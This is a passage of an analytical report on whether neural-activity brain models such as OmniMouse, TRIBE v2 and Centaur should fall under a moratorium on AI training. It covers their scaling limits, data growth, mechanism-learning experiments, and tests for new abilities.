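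The parameters that belong to individual neurons might also be the bottleneck. The identity tables were the same size in every version, so the total number of parameters grew by only about 44% from the smallest version to the largest, even though the shared network grew 58-fold. If accuracy depends on how well each identity vector describes its neuron, and on the length of the recording used to estimate that vector, enlarging the shared network cannot help. Adding mice might not help much either, since each mouse adds new neurons that need their own vectors.

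The remedy would be longer recordings of the same cells. That fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose twins improved with each additional stretch of recording from one mouse watching film. It also fits a 2025 study of decoding images from human brain activity, which, according to Gokce and colleagues, found that accuracy rose mostly with more recording time from the same person. OmniMouse does not settle the question, because Willeke and colleagues kept the length of the identity vector fixed.

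Each of these causes would have different consequences for a moratorium. If noise is the limit, the models will never get much better at predicting single responses. If the limit is narrow stimuli or short recordings, more funding can fix it, and larger networks could then become worthwhile again. Supporters of the tools view who say these models have stopped scaling are therefore relying on the noise explanation, which has the weakest support.

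The data limit is weaker support for restriction than its supporters might think. It implies that a model could predict the mouse visual cortex better, perhaps much better, but not that the model could do anything else.

### The prospect of sudden new abilities

Willeke and colleagues base their suggestion of new capabilities on language models, where small improvements in the loss sometimes led to abilities that smaller models lacked. They cite a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called such abilities *emergent* because nobody could have predicted them by extending the results of smaller models.

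Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Some tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so a model can improve steadily at each part of the answer while its score stays near zero and then suddenly jumps. When they rescored the same outputs with measures that give partial credit, the improvement usually looked smooth.

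If a speech implant decodes each word correctly 80% of the time and errors are independent, it will get a whole ten-word sentence right 11% of the time. At 90% per word, it gets 35% of sentences right, and at 98%, it gets 82% right. The same improvement therefore looks more abrupt if we count perfect sentences than if we count correct words.

This is a strong objection to the idea that scaling produces mysterious leaps, but it offers regulators limited reassurance. A paralysed person needs whole sentences, and someone trying to misuse an AI system needs a whole plan to work. Smooth underlying progress helps regulators anticipate when a model will reach those thresholds only if somebody is already measuring the right thing. For brain models, nobody knows what the right thing would be, because Willeke and colleagues do not specify the new capabilities they have in mind.

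Willeke and colleagues' results provide a little evidence against the analogy with language models. Larger language models have sometimes improved most on harder tasks, and the researchers expected the same of OmniMouse. They made forecasting harder by giving the model less past activity, and population prediction harder by giving it activity from as few as 16 neurons. Larger versions gained no more on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. These were variations on the same tasks, so the result does not rule out other kinds of new ability.

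The one sudden jump was in OmniMouse's score for decoding running speed, which rose from 0.57 in the 5M version to 0.73 in the 20M version. No other increase in model size changed that score by more than 0.02. The 20M version has the same number of transformer layers as the 5M version but doubles the length of each token's vector, so the model may have needed longer vectors to represent information about running. The jump could also have occurred because training ended too early for the smaller versions. In either case, OmniMouse was trained to decode running speed all along, so its sudden improvement is quite different from a language model learning to program.

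Correlation gives partial credit, so improvement measured by it tends to look smooth. The scaling curves therefore help forecast accuracy but are nearly useless for detecting new abilities. Detecting those would require separate tests, at each model size, on tasks the model was not trained to perform.

### How fast the data can grow

If brain models are data-limited, their progress depends on how quickly neuroscientists can record neural activity. Measured in tokens, the gap with language models looks manageable. OmniMouse was trained on 150 billion neural tokens, half the roughly 300 billion text tokens OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion in 2024, about a hundred times OmniMouse's total.

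But a neural token is much less useful for training than a text token. By Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 150 billion tokens of text would support a model with 7.5 billion parameters. OmniMouse stopped improving at 115 million shared parameters, probably because so many of its readings are simultaneous. If the collection holds 2.3 million neurons, the 150 billion readings come from about 21 million moments, with about 7,100 neurons in each. Recording neighbouring neurons together gives more information about each moment than recording one, but nowhere near 7,100 times as much.

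Hours of recording are a fairer measure, although they also ignore how many cells each method captures:

| Collection | Hours | Type of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Core of Wang and colleagues' twin | 15 | Calcium imaging, mice |
| OmniMouse | about 730 | Calcium imaging, mice |
| NDT3 | 2,000 | Spikes, monkeys and people |
| iBrain | 7,160 | Spikes and electrodes inside the skull |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project (planned) | 14,000 | fMRI and MEG, people |

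The figure of 730 hours for OmniMouse is an estimate that assumes 2.3 million neurons and eight readings of each per second. With the project page's count of 3.1 million neurons, it would be about 540 hours. Willeke and colleagues got much of the increase from 15 hours to 730 by pooling recordings that laboratories had already made. Meta similarly went from fMRI recordings of four people for the first version of its TRIBE model to recordings of more than 700 for the second. Once a field has pooled its existing recordings, it has to make new ones to increase its data further.

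At the rate the 5M version improved, raising its score for forecasting with the film from 0.32 to 0.42 would take about 7.6 more doublings of the data, or about 60,000 sessions. Ten microscopes, each running two sessions every working day, would need about 12 years to record them. The work would also take around 14,000 mice at the present average of four or five sessions per mouse. Larger versions learn faster from data, so these estimates are somewhat too high, but they are large enough that no laboratory is likely to close the gap by repeating the same experiment.

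*DIVER-1* (2025), which applies scaling laws to recordings from electrodes inside the skull, cites evidence that training on the same data again is almost as useful as training on new data for about four passes, after which the benefit falls sharply. Takuya Ito told IBM that the cost and difficulty of measuring brains are a central constraint on the field. Some researchers try to get around this constraint by estimating a person's brain activity from information that is easier to collect, such as age or basic physiological readings.

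#### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The most ambitious plan to record new data from people is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, and Stanford has not disclosed how much. The team would need to record about 54 hours a week across all participants. Each person would contribute about 140 hours, far more than most brain-imaging studies collect, which would suit a model that improves mainly with more data from the same brain.

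The project will record participants with both a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and a wearable MEG helmet. The scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre, but it tracks blood flow, which responds over several seconds. The helmet follows activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the hope that a model constrained by both, as well as by what participants do, will reach a resolution that rivals electrodes inside the brain. The project would have to test this hypothesis. The two machines also record one after the other, so the model would have to combine different viewings of the same scene.

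For a moratorium, what the recordings contain matters more than their resolution. The institute plans ten recording campaigns, each adding a different area of mental function. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory, and describe what they experienced. Recordings of mice on a treadmill contain nothing like this, and the case for treating brain models as harmless depends heavily on how little their training recordings contain.

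If half the hours are fMRI and the scanner produces an image of 100,000 points every one and a half seconds, they would yield roughly 1.7 trillion readings, over ten times as many as OmniMouse had. Those readings would come from about 17 million moments, somewhat fewer than the 21 million estimated for OmniMouse, and successive moments would contain overlapping information because blood flow changes slowly.

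The recordings would contain very little language by the standards of AI. If somebody were speaking during every minute of the 14,000 hours, at 150 words a minute, they would contain about 126 million words. Llama 3.1 trained on over 100,000 times as many tokens. A network trained only on these recordings would also get a very noisy measurement of the listeners' brain activity. That signal might make each word more informative, but it would have to make each word thousands of times more informative to make up the difference.

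The project may also take longer than planned. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported on 11 November that the team was still waiting for approval from Stanford's ethics board to recruit participants. The Transmitter noted open questions about the project's feasibility and scientific use.

Brain implants could increase the supply of recordings faster than scanners, because they record while people go about their lives. Neuralink's trial participants have already streamed more than three times as many hours as Stanford plans to collect. Those recordings belong to the company and come from small patches of cortex in a few people. But if implants became common, the hours would grow with the number of users and would not be limited by scanner time.

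### What each view can claim

Supporters of the tools view can argue that present models gain little from size. OmniMouse barely improved when its shared parameters increased from 115 million to 348 million, so a limit on very large training runs would do little harm to this kind of neuroscience today. They can also point out that new data arrives slowly because researchers have to record it. Developers of language models could multiply their training data fiftyfold in four years because people had already written the text.

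The plateau most likely comes from a shortage of varied recordings, so it does not show that the models have reached a natural limit. Larger networks gained more from extra data than small ones did. If someone supplied ten or a hundred times as much data, the demand for computing power would probably rise too. A rule that relied on brain models staying small would have to allow for that.

Supporters of restriction can claim that no one knows how far brain models will keep improving with scale, and that the recordings are about to move from mice watching films to people using language and memory. They have much weaker grounds for claiming that scale will turn a brain model into a general learner. The scaling experiments measured how well models predicted neural activity, movements and behaviour, and none found an ability outside those tasks. The one study here that also tracked an ordinary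 AI skill, image recognition, found that training on brain data made it slightly worse.

The Stanford team plans to measure scaling curves as it collects data and says it will release its datasets and models to researchers worldwide. The curves would provide the first good test in people of whether larger networks begin to perform better again as recordings become more varied. Releasing the data would also let anyone else train on it, including developers whose interest in brains is secondary.

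## Whether the models learn how the brain works or only predict it

A scaling curve shows how accurately a model predicts neurons' responses, but not how it makes those predictions. Of two models with the same score, one might have learned something like the procedure the brain uses, while the other might have learned many separate regularities about which responses tend to follow which films.

A moratorium would have reason to treat the two kinds of network differently. If a network had captured how a brain learns or reasons, it might be able to learn or reason about anything that brain can. It would be closer to both a brain emulation and a general learner than any current neural-activity model. A network that captured only the statistics of responses would be more like a measuring instrument, which is reliable only within the range it was calibrated for.

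### A network that predicted orbits without gravity

Neuroscientists can't easily check whether a model has learned the brain's procedure, because nobody knows what that procedure is. Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test because physicists know the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation.

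Each of their 10 million training sequences listed the positions of the sun and planets in one imaginary solar system at regular intervals, a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the rest. The researchers turned the positions into tokens by sorting each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and trained the transformer to predict the next token. It had 109 million parameters, about as many as the shared network of OmniMouse-80M. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

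Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had worked this out should need very little help to calculate a force. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network slightly further, to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, and gave it the right answer at 1% of the points. Its forces at the other points were poor.

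They then repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The software returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), depends only on the mass of one body, and three of the five did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law on every sample, so the search method did not cause the failure.

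Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had assembled piecemeal rules, each of which worked for part of the data. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the current board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct one. Training had preserved only as much information about the board as the network needed to predict the next move. Training a brain model to predict the next second of activity also favours keeping only what the prediction needs.

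Astronomy offers an earlier example of prediction without the right explanation. Ptolemy's followers predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years by adding circles that ride on other circles. According to The Transmitter's essay on AI and understanding, accuracy barely improved when Newton's theory replaced theirs. The advantage of Newton's theory was that a single law covered every orbit, falling apples and the tides.

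### The network that did find the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit network had failed and got a better result with a few changes to its design. Andreas Tolias, one of the team, also worked on the mouse digital twin.

Liu and colleagues first replaced the bins with coordinates given as plain numbers. Neighbouring positions in different bins begin as unrelated vectors, so a network has to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear reading of position from these vectors had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. That is too imprecise to give accurate distances, which the law of gravitation requires. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors before they grew.

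A network that received the last 100 positions made better predictions but still did not learn gravity. It encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only partly, at about 0.9. It seemed to work as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had, by fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing the curve.

What brought out the force was a short memory. When Liu and colleagues let the network use only the last two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics, because for a short time step Δt

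next position ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM rₜ / |rₜ|³

where rₜ is the planet's present position measured from the sun, rₜ₋₁ is the one before it, and GM is the strength of the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun.

This shows that transformers can find a mechanism. It is less encouraging for brain models, partly because the network with the long memory predicted better even though it represented gravity badly. Developers of neural-activity models choose between models by their prediction scores, so they would have picked that network.

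The researchers also chose a memory of two steps because they already knew the physics, and they looked for force because they knew it should be there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that looking for a known quantity is a limitation. Nobody knows what the equivalent restriction would be for a mouse's visual cortex.

Liu and colleagues also used an easier test than Vafa and colleagues had. They showed that someone can read the force out of the network's internal values, while Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a network relies on the law when it takes up a new task. Vafa and colleagues argue that internal values can contain several descriptions of the same situation, so reading one out doesn't reveal which one the network uses.

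### What the brain models have picked up

In *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University apply the orbit result to neuroscience. They accept that the mouse model of Wang and colleagues predicts very well, and that the numbers it assigns to neurons partly match the neurons' anatomy, but they say this does not show how the circuits of the cortex compute. They argue that without evidence of mechanism, neuroscience risks exchanging one black box for another that is about as complicated.

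A digital twin would be an excellent simulator if no test could tell its activity apart from a real animal's, but Serre and Pavlick say it still would not explain how the animal's brain works.

Their most telling example is Centaur, a model of behaviour that predicts the choices people make in psychology experiments. It appeared in *Nature* at about the same time as the mouse model. It beat older theories at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data, and training also improved its match to brain scans. Critics then found that in some cases it stayed accurate when they withheld the task description. It was using patterns in the sequence of choices, which is not how people decide. A neural-activity model could score well in a similar way, for example by tracking how alert the mouse is, while capturing very little about vision.

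Serre and Pavlick are still open to the approach. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), Pavlick and another Brown researcher predicted that self-supervised training will transform their field. But Serre and Pavlick doubt that scale alone will be enough. Evolution and development shaped the brain's mechanisms along a particular path, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on more data to follow it. They suggest building evolutionary and developmental constraints into the network, much as Liu and colleagues built in a short memory.

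Defenders of the models have a good reply, which is that pooling data across animals works. A network that had only memorised its training mice would not help with a new mouse, and the twin's core clearly did. It could help because animals doing the same thing share patterns of activity. These patterns are *low-dimensional*, meaning that a short list of numbers summarises what thousands of cells are doing. The Transmitter's essay on why these models work compares the shared patterns to the grammar of a language, which a network can learn from many authors and then find in a new one.

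So the models have found something real about brains, which a hostile reading of the orbit experiment might miss, but it may not be a mechanism. A network trained on thousands of solar systems can predict the orbits in a new one without learning the law of gravity, because all planets move in ellipses. Shared activity patterns in the brain may likewise be a regularity that some deeper process produces. Finding them would still be progress, since Kepler's ellipses helped Newton find his law.

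The essay on pooling leaves open whether anyone will be able to compress what the models have learned into ideas a person can understand. It refers to a story by Jorge Luis Borges about cartographers who made a map as large and detailed as their empire, from which nobody could learn anything.

Some researchers now study the networks much as they would study brains. One team trained a second network to search for interpretable features inside a transformer that had learned from calcium imaging. Writing in The Transmitter about language models that resemble the brain, the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva argues that a model's good score on brain data rarely explains why it resembles the brain. She proposes locating a mechanism inside the network, disturbing it and checking whether the match with the brain worsens.

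On present evidence, neural-activity models look more like instruments than copies of how a brain thinks. For a regulator, that counts against calling them emulations, but it is weaker evidence that they can't become general learners. Serre and Pavlick describe the same uncertainty in ordinary AI about what models have learned. Researchers agree that language models represent grammar but still argue over whether networks that play games have learned the rules. Language models write working software despite this uncertainty. The narrow training data are a better argument that neural-activity models can't become general learners.

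### Brunton, Mineault and the missing body

Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault published their debate over prediction and explanation in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026, as part of Dual Perspectives, a format for opposing views. According to The Transmitter, they planned to continue the debate in person four days later, at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience in Washington.

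They also disagreed over whether a model needs a body to explain the brain. They don't dispute that including a body is useful, and Mineault's own *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposed digital twins that have one.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that a model of the brain alone can't learn how the brain works, because the body shapes what the brain does. The essay says models of isolated brains tend to miss three features of animal intelligence: feedback, biomechanics and modularity. Feedback is the easiest to see in the mouse experiments. When a free mouse turns its head, the view changes, and the new view affects where it turns next. The mice recorded for the digital twin could not affect the films they watched, so the recordings leave out the effect of movement on the view. Biomechanics matters because muscles and tendons do some of the work of moving, so a neural command to a leg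 is hard to interpret without the leg.

The opposing argument is that, given enough recordings of activity and behaviour, a network could in principle learn how muscles turn neural signals into movement and how the eyes turn light into neural signals. The essay on why neural models work discusses this possibility but gives reasons to doubt it. These conversions depend on attention, engagement and the state of the body, perhaps even on the animal's whole life, and nobody knows how much data would cover all of that. This difficulty has led some researchers to train models on the whole loop of brain, body and surroundings.

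Giving a model a body would help science and complicate its classification. A twin that steers a simulated mouse takes actions, which is one of the things that make people nervous about AI, whereas a twin that predicts a mouse's visual cortex outputs numbers for a scientist to read. The University of Waterloo in Canada already has a brain model with a body. Imprint's *Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience hosts interdisciplinary research day* (2026) describes Spaun 3.0, whose robotic body walks around a courtyard opening boxes. It can later recall where the hidden objects were and report how certain it is. Chris Eliasmith, who presented it, compares its performance with that of the human hippocampus.

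Unlike OmniMouse, Spaun is built from brain-like parts to carry out tasks and is not fitted to recordings of one animal's cells. Scientists may learn more about memory from it than from a model that predicts neural activity much more accurately. A robot that opens boxes also acts, but it is not a frontier AI system, so the ability to act cannot by itself make a brain model dangerous.

### A cortex simulated cell by cell

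In late 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Its builders started from measurements of how different types of cell behave and how the regions of the cortex connect, then ran the simulation to see what such a network would do. They did not train it to match responses to films.

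Simulations of this kind go back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who described the nerve impulse with equations in four variables. The equations predict the shape of a spike and also explain it by describing how sodium rushes into the cell and potassium leaves more slowly. Changing the sodium term represents a physical change in the cell. But few of the numbers inside OmniMouse correspond to anything a scientist could identify in a mouse.

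In a *lesion*, an injury or an experimenter destroys some cells. To model this in a cell-by-cell simulation, a researcher deletes those cells and runs the simulation again. The deletion also removes their synapses, so their former targets receive less input, and the effect spreads from there.

The twin can't do this, as its neurons do not affect one another. OmniMouse does use some neurons to predict others, but simulating a lesion in it would give misleading results, because its training data show which activity tends to occur together, and predicting a lesion's effects requires knowing what causes what. Suppose neurons 17 and 18 both fire more when the mouse is alert, and a researcher sets neuron 17 to zero to imitate its death. In the training data, neuron 17 was silent only when mice were drowsy, so the network will tend to predict less activity in neuron 18 too, even though killing one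 cell would not make a real mouse drowsy. Masking neuron 17 instead doesn't help, because a mask means only that its activity is unknown.

Drugs and learning raise similar difficulties:

| Question | Neural-activity model | Cell-by-cell simulation |
|---|---|---|
| How will this recorded neuron respond to a new film? | Can answer, and researchers can check it in the same mouse | Can't answer, because its cells represent types and not one mouse's neurons |
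| What happens if these cells die? | Needs recordings from animals with such lesions | Can answer, as far as its wiring is right |
| What will a drug do? | Needs recordings from animals that received the drug | Can answer if scientists know which channels or synapses the drug changes |
| How will responses change after learning? | Needs new recordings after the learning | Can answer only if its builders add correct rules for changing synapses |

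The simulation can answer more of the questions in the table than the twin can, but its answers may be wrong. Researchers have measured the connections between most pairs of cell types only roughly, and a wrong value could easily go unnoticed in a simulation of ten million neurons. The simulation's wiring is also based on general measurements, so it does not reproduce any particular mouse's brain. The twin has fewer uses, but its predictions have held up better when researchers check them in living animals.

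The two approaches could help each other. A twin could supply the responses that a simulation should reproduce, and the simulation could show what causes them, which the twin does not. The researchers also overlap, since Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation, is a coauthor of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* with Mineault and Tolias.

### Emulating a brain from recordings alone

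Because mapping the wiring of a whole human brain looks so difficult, some supporters of emulation have wondered whether they could skip it. Developers would instead record a person's brain for long enough to train a network that responds as the brain does. If this worked, a neural-activity model would be an early stage of an emulation.

The principle has some support. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training general AI models on human brain data, points out that everything people write or say comes out of their brain activity, so unlimited recordings should make it possible to reconstruct any sentence a language model was trained on. The paper calls this an unrealistic upper bound, but it is the right place to start because it shows what even perfect data would deliver. Such data would recover the sentences people produced, while an emulation has to produce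 what they would have said in situations that never arose.

It is hard to learn how a brain works from recordings of its activity, partly because much of what a brain stores is not in use at any moment. A memory of a childhood kitchen presumably persists in the strengths of synapses, but it leaves little trace in a recording unless something brings it to mind. The Stanford project plans to record about 140 hours per person. A forty-year-old has been awake for well over 200,000 hours, so the recording would cover less than a thousandth of the waking life that shaped their brain.

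Resolution is a second obstacle. Each point in an image from the Stanford scanner covers tens of thousands of neurons. Electrodes record single neurons, but only a tiny fraction of the 86 billion or so in a human brain.

Even a complete recording would leave the wiring ambiguous. If two neurons fire together, one may drive the other, or a third cell may drive both. Different circuits can produce the same activity in every recording made so far and different activity in the next. Stimulating one cell and watching the others would settle many such cases, but it is slow. Stimulating each of the 60,000 excitatory neurons in the MICrONS map ten times, at one stimulation per second, would take a week without a break, and the map covers only a tiny piece of one mouse's brain.

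Field surveys treat recordings as a complement to a scan, not a substitute for one. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* organises brain emulation around three capabilities: recording neural activity, mapping the wiring, and building models from both. A wiring map shows which cells connect but gives little information about how strong each connection is in a living animal. Recordings can help fill in those strengths once the map has ruled out most of the possible circuits.

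The gap is more serious for the plan to use emulations during a moratorium, because that plan relies on a copy keeping human motives. A network trained only on recordings might imitate a person very well in the circumstances of the recordings, as the orbit network did with solar systems like those in its training set. The plan would then give it problems the person never faced, where a predictor without the right mechanism is most likely to go wrong. Its earlier success at imitation would have given people a reason to trust it.

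### What the models lack, and how to check

Unlike real brains, current neural-activity models don't change their own weights with experience, have no goals, and don't act. These limits are not a permanent safeguard. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release too, but the model can still pick up a new task from examples in its input. Companies later enabled language models to act by connecting them to other software. A drafter who wants to rely on the limits of brain models therefore needs tests that would detect a change, and the orbit experiment suggests how to build them.

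Researchers could train a neural-activity model on recordings from a detailed brain simulation, such as the one run on Fugaku, as if the recordings came from a mouse. They would know every connection in advance, as Vafa and colleagues knew the law of gravitation. Given a few examples of true connections, a model that had learned the circuit should predict the rest correctly, and its predictions should be the same from one sample of data to the next. A model that had not learned it would probably produce a different wiring rule for each sample.

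*Silencing cells.* Biologists can use light to switch off chosen neurons in a living mouse. A model trained only on undisturbed activity could then be tested on predicting what the other neurons do next. This would directly test whether it has learned cause and effect, and success would bring it much closer to an emulation.

Experimenters could test whether a model predicts the effects of learning by recording a mouse, teaching it that one pattern means food, and recording it again. The model would receive the first recording and the details of the training, and would have to predict the second recording. A simpler test would freeze the model's weights and check whether its forecasts for an unfamiliar animal improve as the model receives more of a session. Some improvement would be unremarkable, since any statistical model does better with more context, but improvement on a kind of task missing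 from the model's training data would be a sign of something more general.

*Goals and action.* Evaluators could connect the frozen network to a simulated body, reward it for finding food, and train only a small controller on top. They would also need to test the same network before it had trained on any brain data, or they could credit pretraining with too much. In the Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues found that a transformer pretrained on millions of games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84).

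A model that recovered circuits or predicted the effects of silencing neurons would be better science and a step towards emulation, and the drafters of a moratorium would have to decide whether they wanted emulation. A model that learned new kinds of task, or that became quicker to pursue goals unrelated to brains because it was trained on them, would be starting to look like the general learner that supporters of restriction describe.

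## General AI inside brain models, and brain data inside general AI

Some brain models contain a general AI model. Meta's TRIBE v2 uses three pretrained networks, including a language model, to predict a person's brain activity during a film. OmniMouse, by contrast, learned to process its films from random starting weights. Researchers have also begun to use brain recordings to improve AI. Drafters of a moratorium would find it harder to exempt tools that contain a general model or help improve one.

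### How TRIBE v2 predicts a brain scan

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe a pipeline that sends a film's transcript, soundtrack and images to separate pretrained backbones:

- Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, processes each spoken word together with the 1,024 words before it
- Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech model, processes the soundtrack a minute at a time
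- V-JEPA 2 Giant, a video model, processes the latest four seconds of film

The researchers use these networks' internal values, sampled twice for every second of film, rather than their normal outputs, such as Llama's prediction of the next word. A linear layer shrinks each network's values to 384 numbers, and the three sets together make a vector of 1,152 numbers.

An eight-layer transformer then processes 100 seconds of these vectors at a time, which lets it account for the delay in blood flow. A final layer, with separate weights for each person, predicts the fMRI signal once a second at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex and 8,802 points beneath it. Training on brain scans adjusts only the layers after the backbones, so Llama's weights don't change.

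d'Ascoli and colleagues randomly hid some of the inputs during training so that the model could also handle silent films and podcasts. In a tenth of cases they replaced the personal final layer with a shared one, which can predict the response of someone the model has no scans of.

The collection holds more than 1,100 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The model was trained on about 450 hours from 25 of them and tested on the other 695. For each film or story, the researchers averaged the group's responses and measured how well the model's prediction correlated with that average. On the cleanest dataset the correlation was nearly 0.4, about twice that of the median person's own scan, partly because a single scan is very noisy. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the average response.

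The model improved further after training on up to an hour of scans from a new person. Its predictions for that person were two to four times as accurate as those of a linear model trained only on that person's scans.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also ran classic experiments on the model. When they gave it photographs that flashed up for one second, it predicted activity in the areas known to respond to faces, places, bodies and written words. It also predicted that sentences would engage the left side of the brain more than lists of words do.

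It is less suited to experiments that depend on where something appears. To save memory, the researchers averaged the video model's values over the whole frame. This discards position, and they expect it to hurt predictions in the early visual areas. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) lists three well-established findings that the original evaluation left out: the map of the visual field in early visual cortex, the map of pitch in auditory cortex, and the response to motion in one visual area. Its author set out to test all three.

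### What would remain without the backbones

TRIBE v2's trained layers can't work without the backbones, because the backbones' features are the only description of the film those layers receive. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 clearly outperformed a simpler linear model, but they gave both models the same backbone features, so the comparison measures the benefit of the transformer. Measuring what the backbones contribute would require running the same pipeline with untrained networks in their place.

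Retrained on one kind of input at a time, TRIBE v2 had its best average score across the cortex with video, followed by audio and then text. This evidence is only partial, but it suggests that a ban covering only language models might lower the model's average score relatively little. The drop would be largest in the language areas and much of the prefrontal cortex, where text was the best single predictor. These areas also matter most for studying human thought.

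A ban on all three backbones would do more damage. A network that started from random weights would have to learn English from the scans and the roughly 59,000 sentences in the training films and podcasts. Vision would probably suffer less, since OmniMouse and Wang and colleagues' twin learned to process film from neural recordings alone, although both model only mice.

The finished model might not need to be large. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) reported that Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained large networks to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to photographs, and beat competing models by more than 30%. They then compressed the large model to about a thousandth of its size, small enough to attach to an email. They could also see how the small model worked. Its units start from shared features, such as edges and colours, and combine them in different ways,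 so some units respond to dots. However, they made the small model from the large one, so the result does not show that they could have skipped the large one.

A language backbone can also score well for the wrong reason. Mariya Toneva writes in The Transmitter that models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a model that tracks the length of written words appears to track speech. When her group disrupted the information about word length inside a model, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Similar tests on TRIBE v2 could show which of its predictions depend on what Llama learned about meaning and which depend on simple features that a much smaller network could supply.

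TRIBE v2 would also fall below a limit on computing power. Running the backbones over all the material took 128 graphics cards for a day, and training the later layers took one card for a day. Even if every card had run at top speed, the total would be about 10^21 operations, a tenth of the level at which MIRI would start to monitor a training run. Training the backbones took the most computation, but other teams had already done it.

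Banning TRIBE v2 would not hinder a developer of general AI, who can download Llama without it. The harder case is a developer who wants to train a new, stronger backbone during a halt on the grounds that it would improve brain predictions.

The same question applies to *Centaur*, the model of human choices that critics found sometimes ignored the task, even though it uses no neural data. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2025, fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. They added weights equal to about 0.15% of the original model's.

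TRIBE v2 uses a language model as a component, while Centaur is itself a language model, almost all of it Llama. An exemption for models trained on brain recordings would not cover Centaur, although psychologists use it for much the same purpose as neuroscientists use TRIBE v2. Exempting Centaur as a tool for studying the mind would mean exempting a general model with a small addition.

### Training AI on brain recordings

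In *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), Meta lists better AI systems among the model's hoped-for uses, alongside neuroscience and the treatment of brain disorders, and talks of guiding AI development by principles from neuroscience. Meta released the weights and code under a licence that forbids commercial use.

Researchers had tried to improve AI with neural data long before this. In 2019 Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at photographs. They then trained a network to classify images, with a penalty when the similarities between its internal responses to different images didn't match those between the mouse neurons' responses. Adding a penalty to steer what a network learns is called *regularisation*. The recordings were too noisy to use directly, so the team first trained a model, a forerunner of today's digital twins, to predict the neurons'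 responses and calculated the similarities from its predictions.

The regularised network classified clean images about as well as an ordinary one. It did much better than the ordinary and control networks on noisy images, and it was harder to fool with *adversarial* images, which are altered slightly to cause a mistake. In 2021 Shahd Safarani and colleagues reported a similar gain from training one network both to classify images and to predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex.

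The mouse recordings may not have been necessary, though. In 2023 Li, Tolias and others found that the more robust networks relied more on the coarse structure of an image and less on fine detail, and that blurring images gave some protection against both noise and adversarial changes. An engineer can therefore add part of what the network gained from the mice, a preference for coarse structure, without recording any animals.

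In newer work, networks that Gokce and colleagues trained on brain responses became slightly worse at recognising images, so that work does not show that brain data improves ordinary accuracy either.

#### Brain-tuning of language models

Toneva's group made the most direct attempt with language. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Toneva fine-tuned pretrained speech models from three families on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The tuned models predicted activity in the brain's language areas better and relied less on low-level features of speech to do so. They also improved on several ordinary speech tasks, which is the best evidence so far that brain data can help a language model with something other than predicting brain activity.

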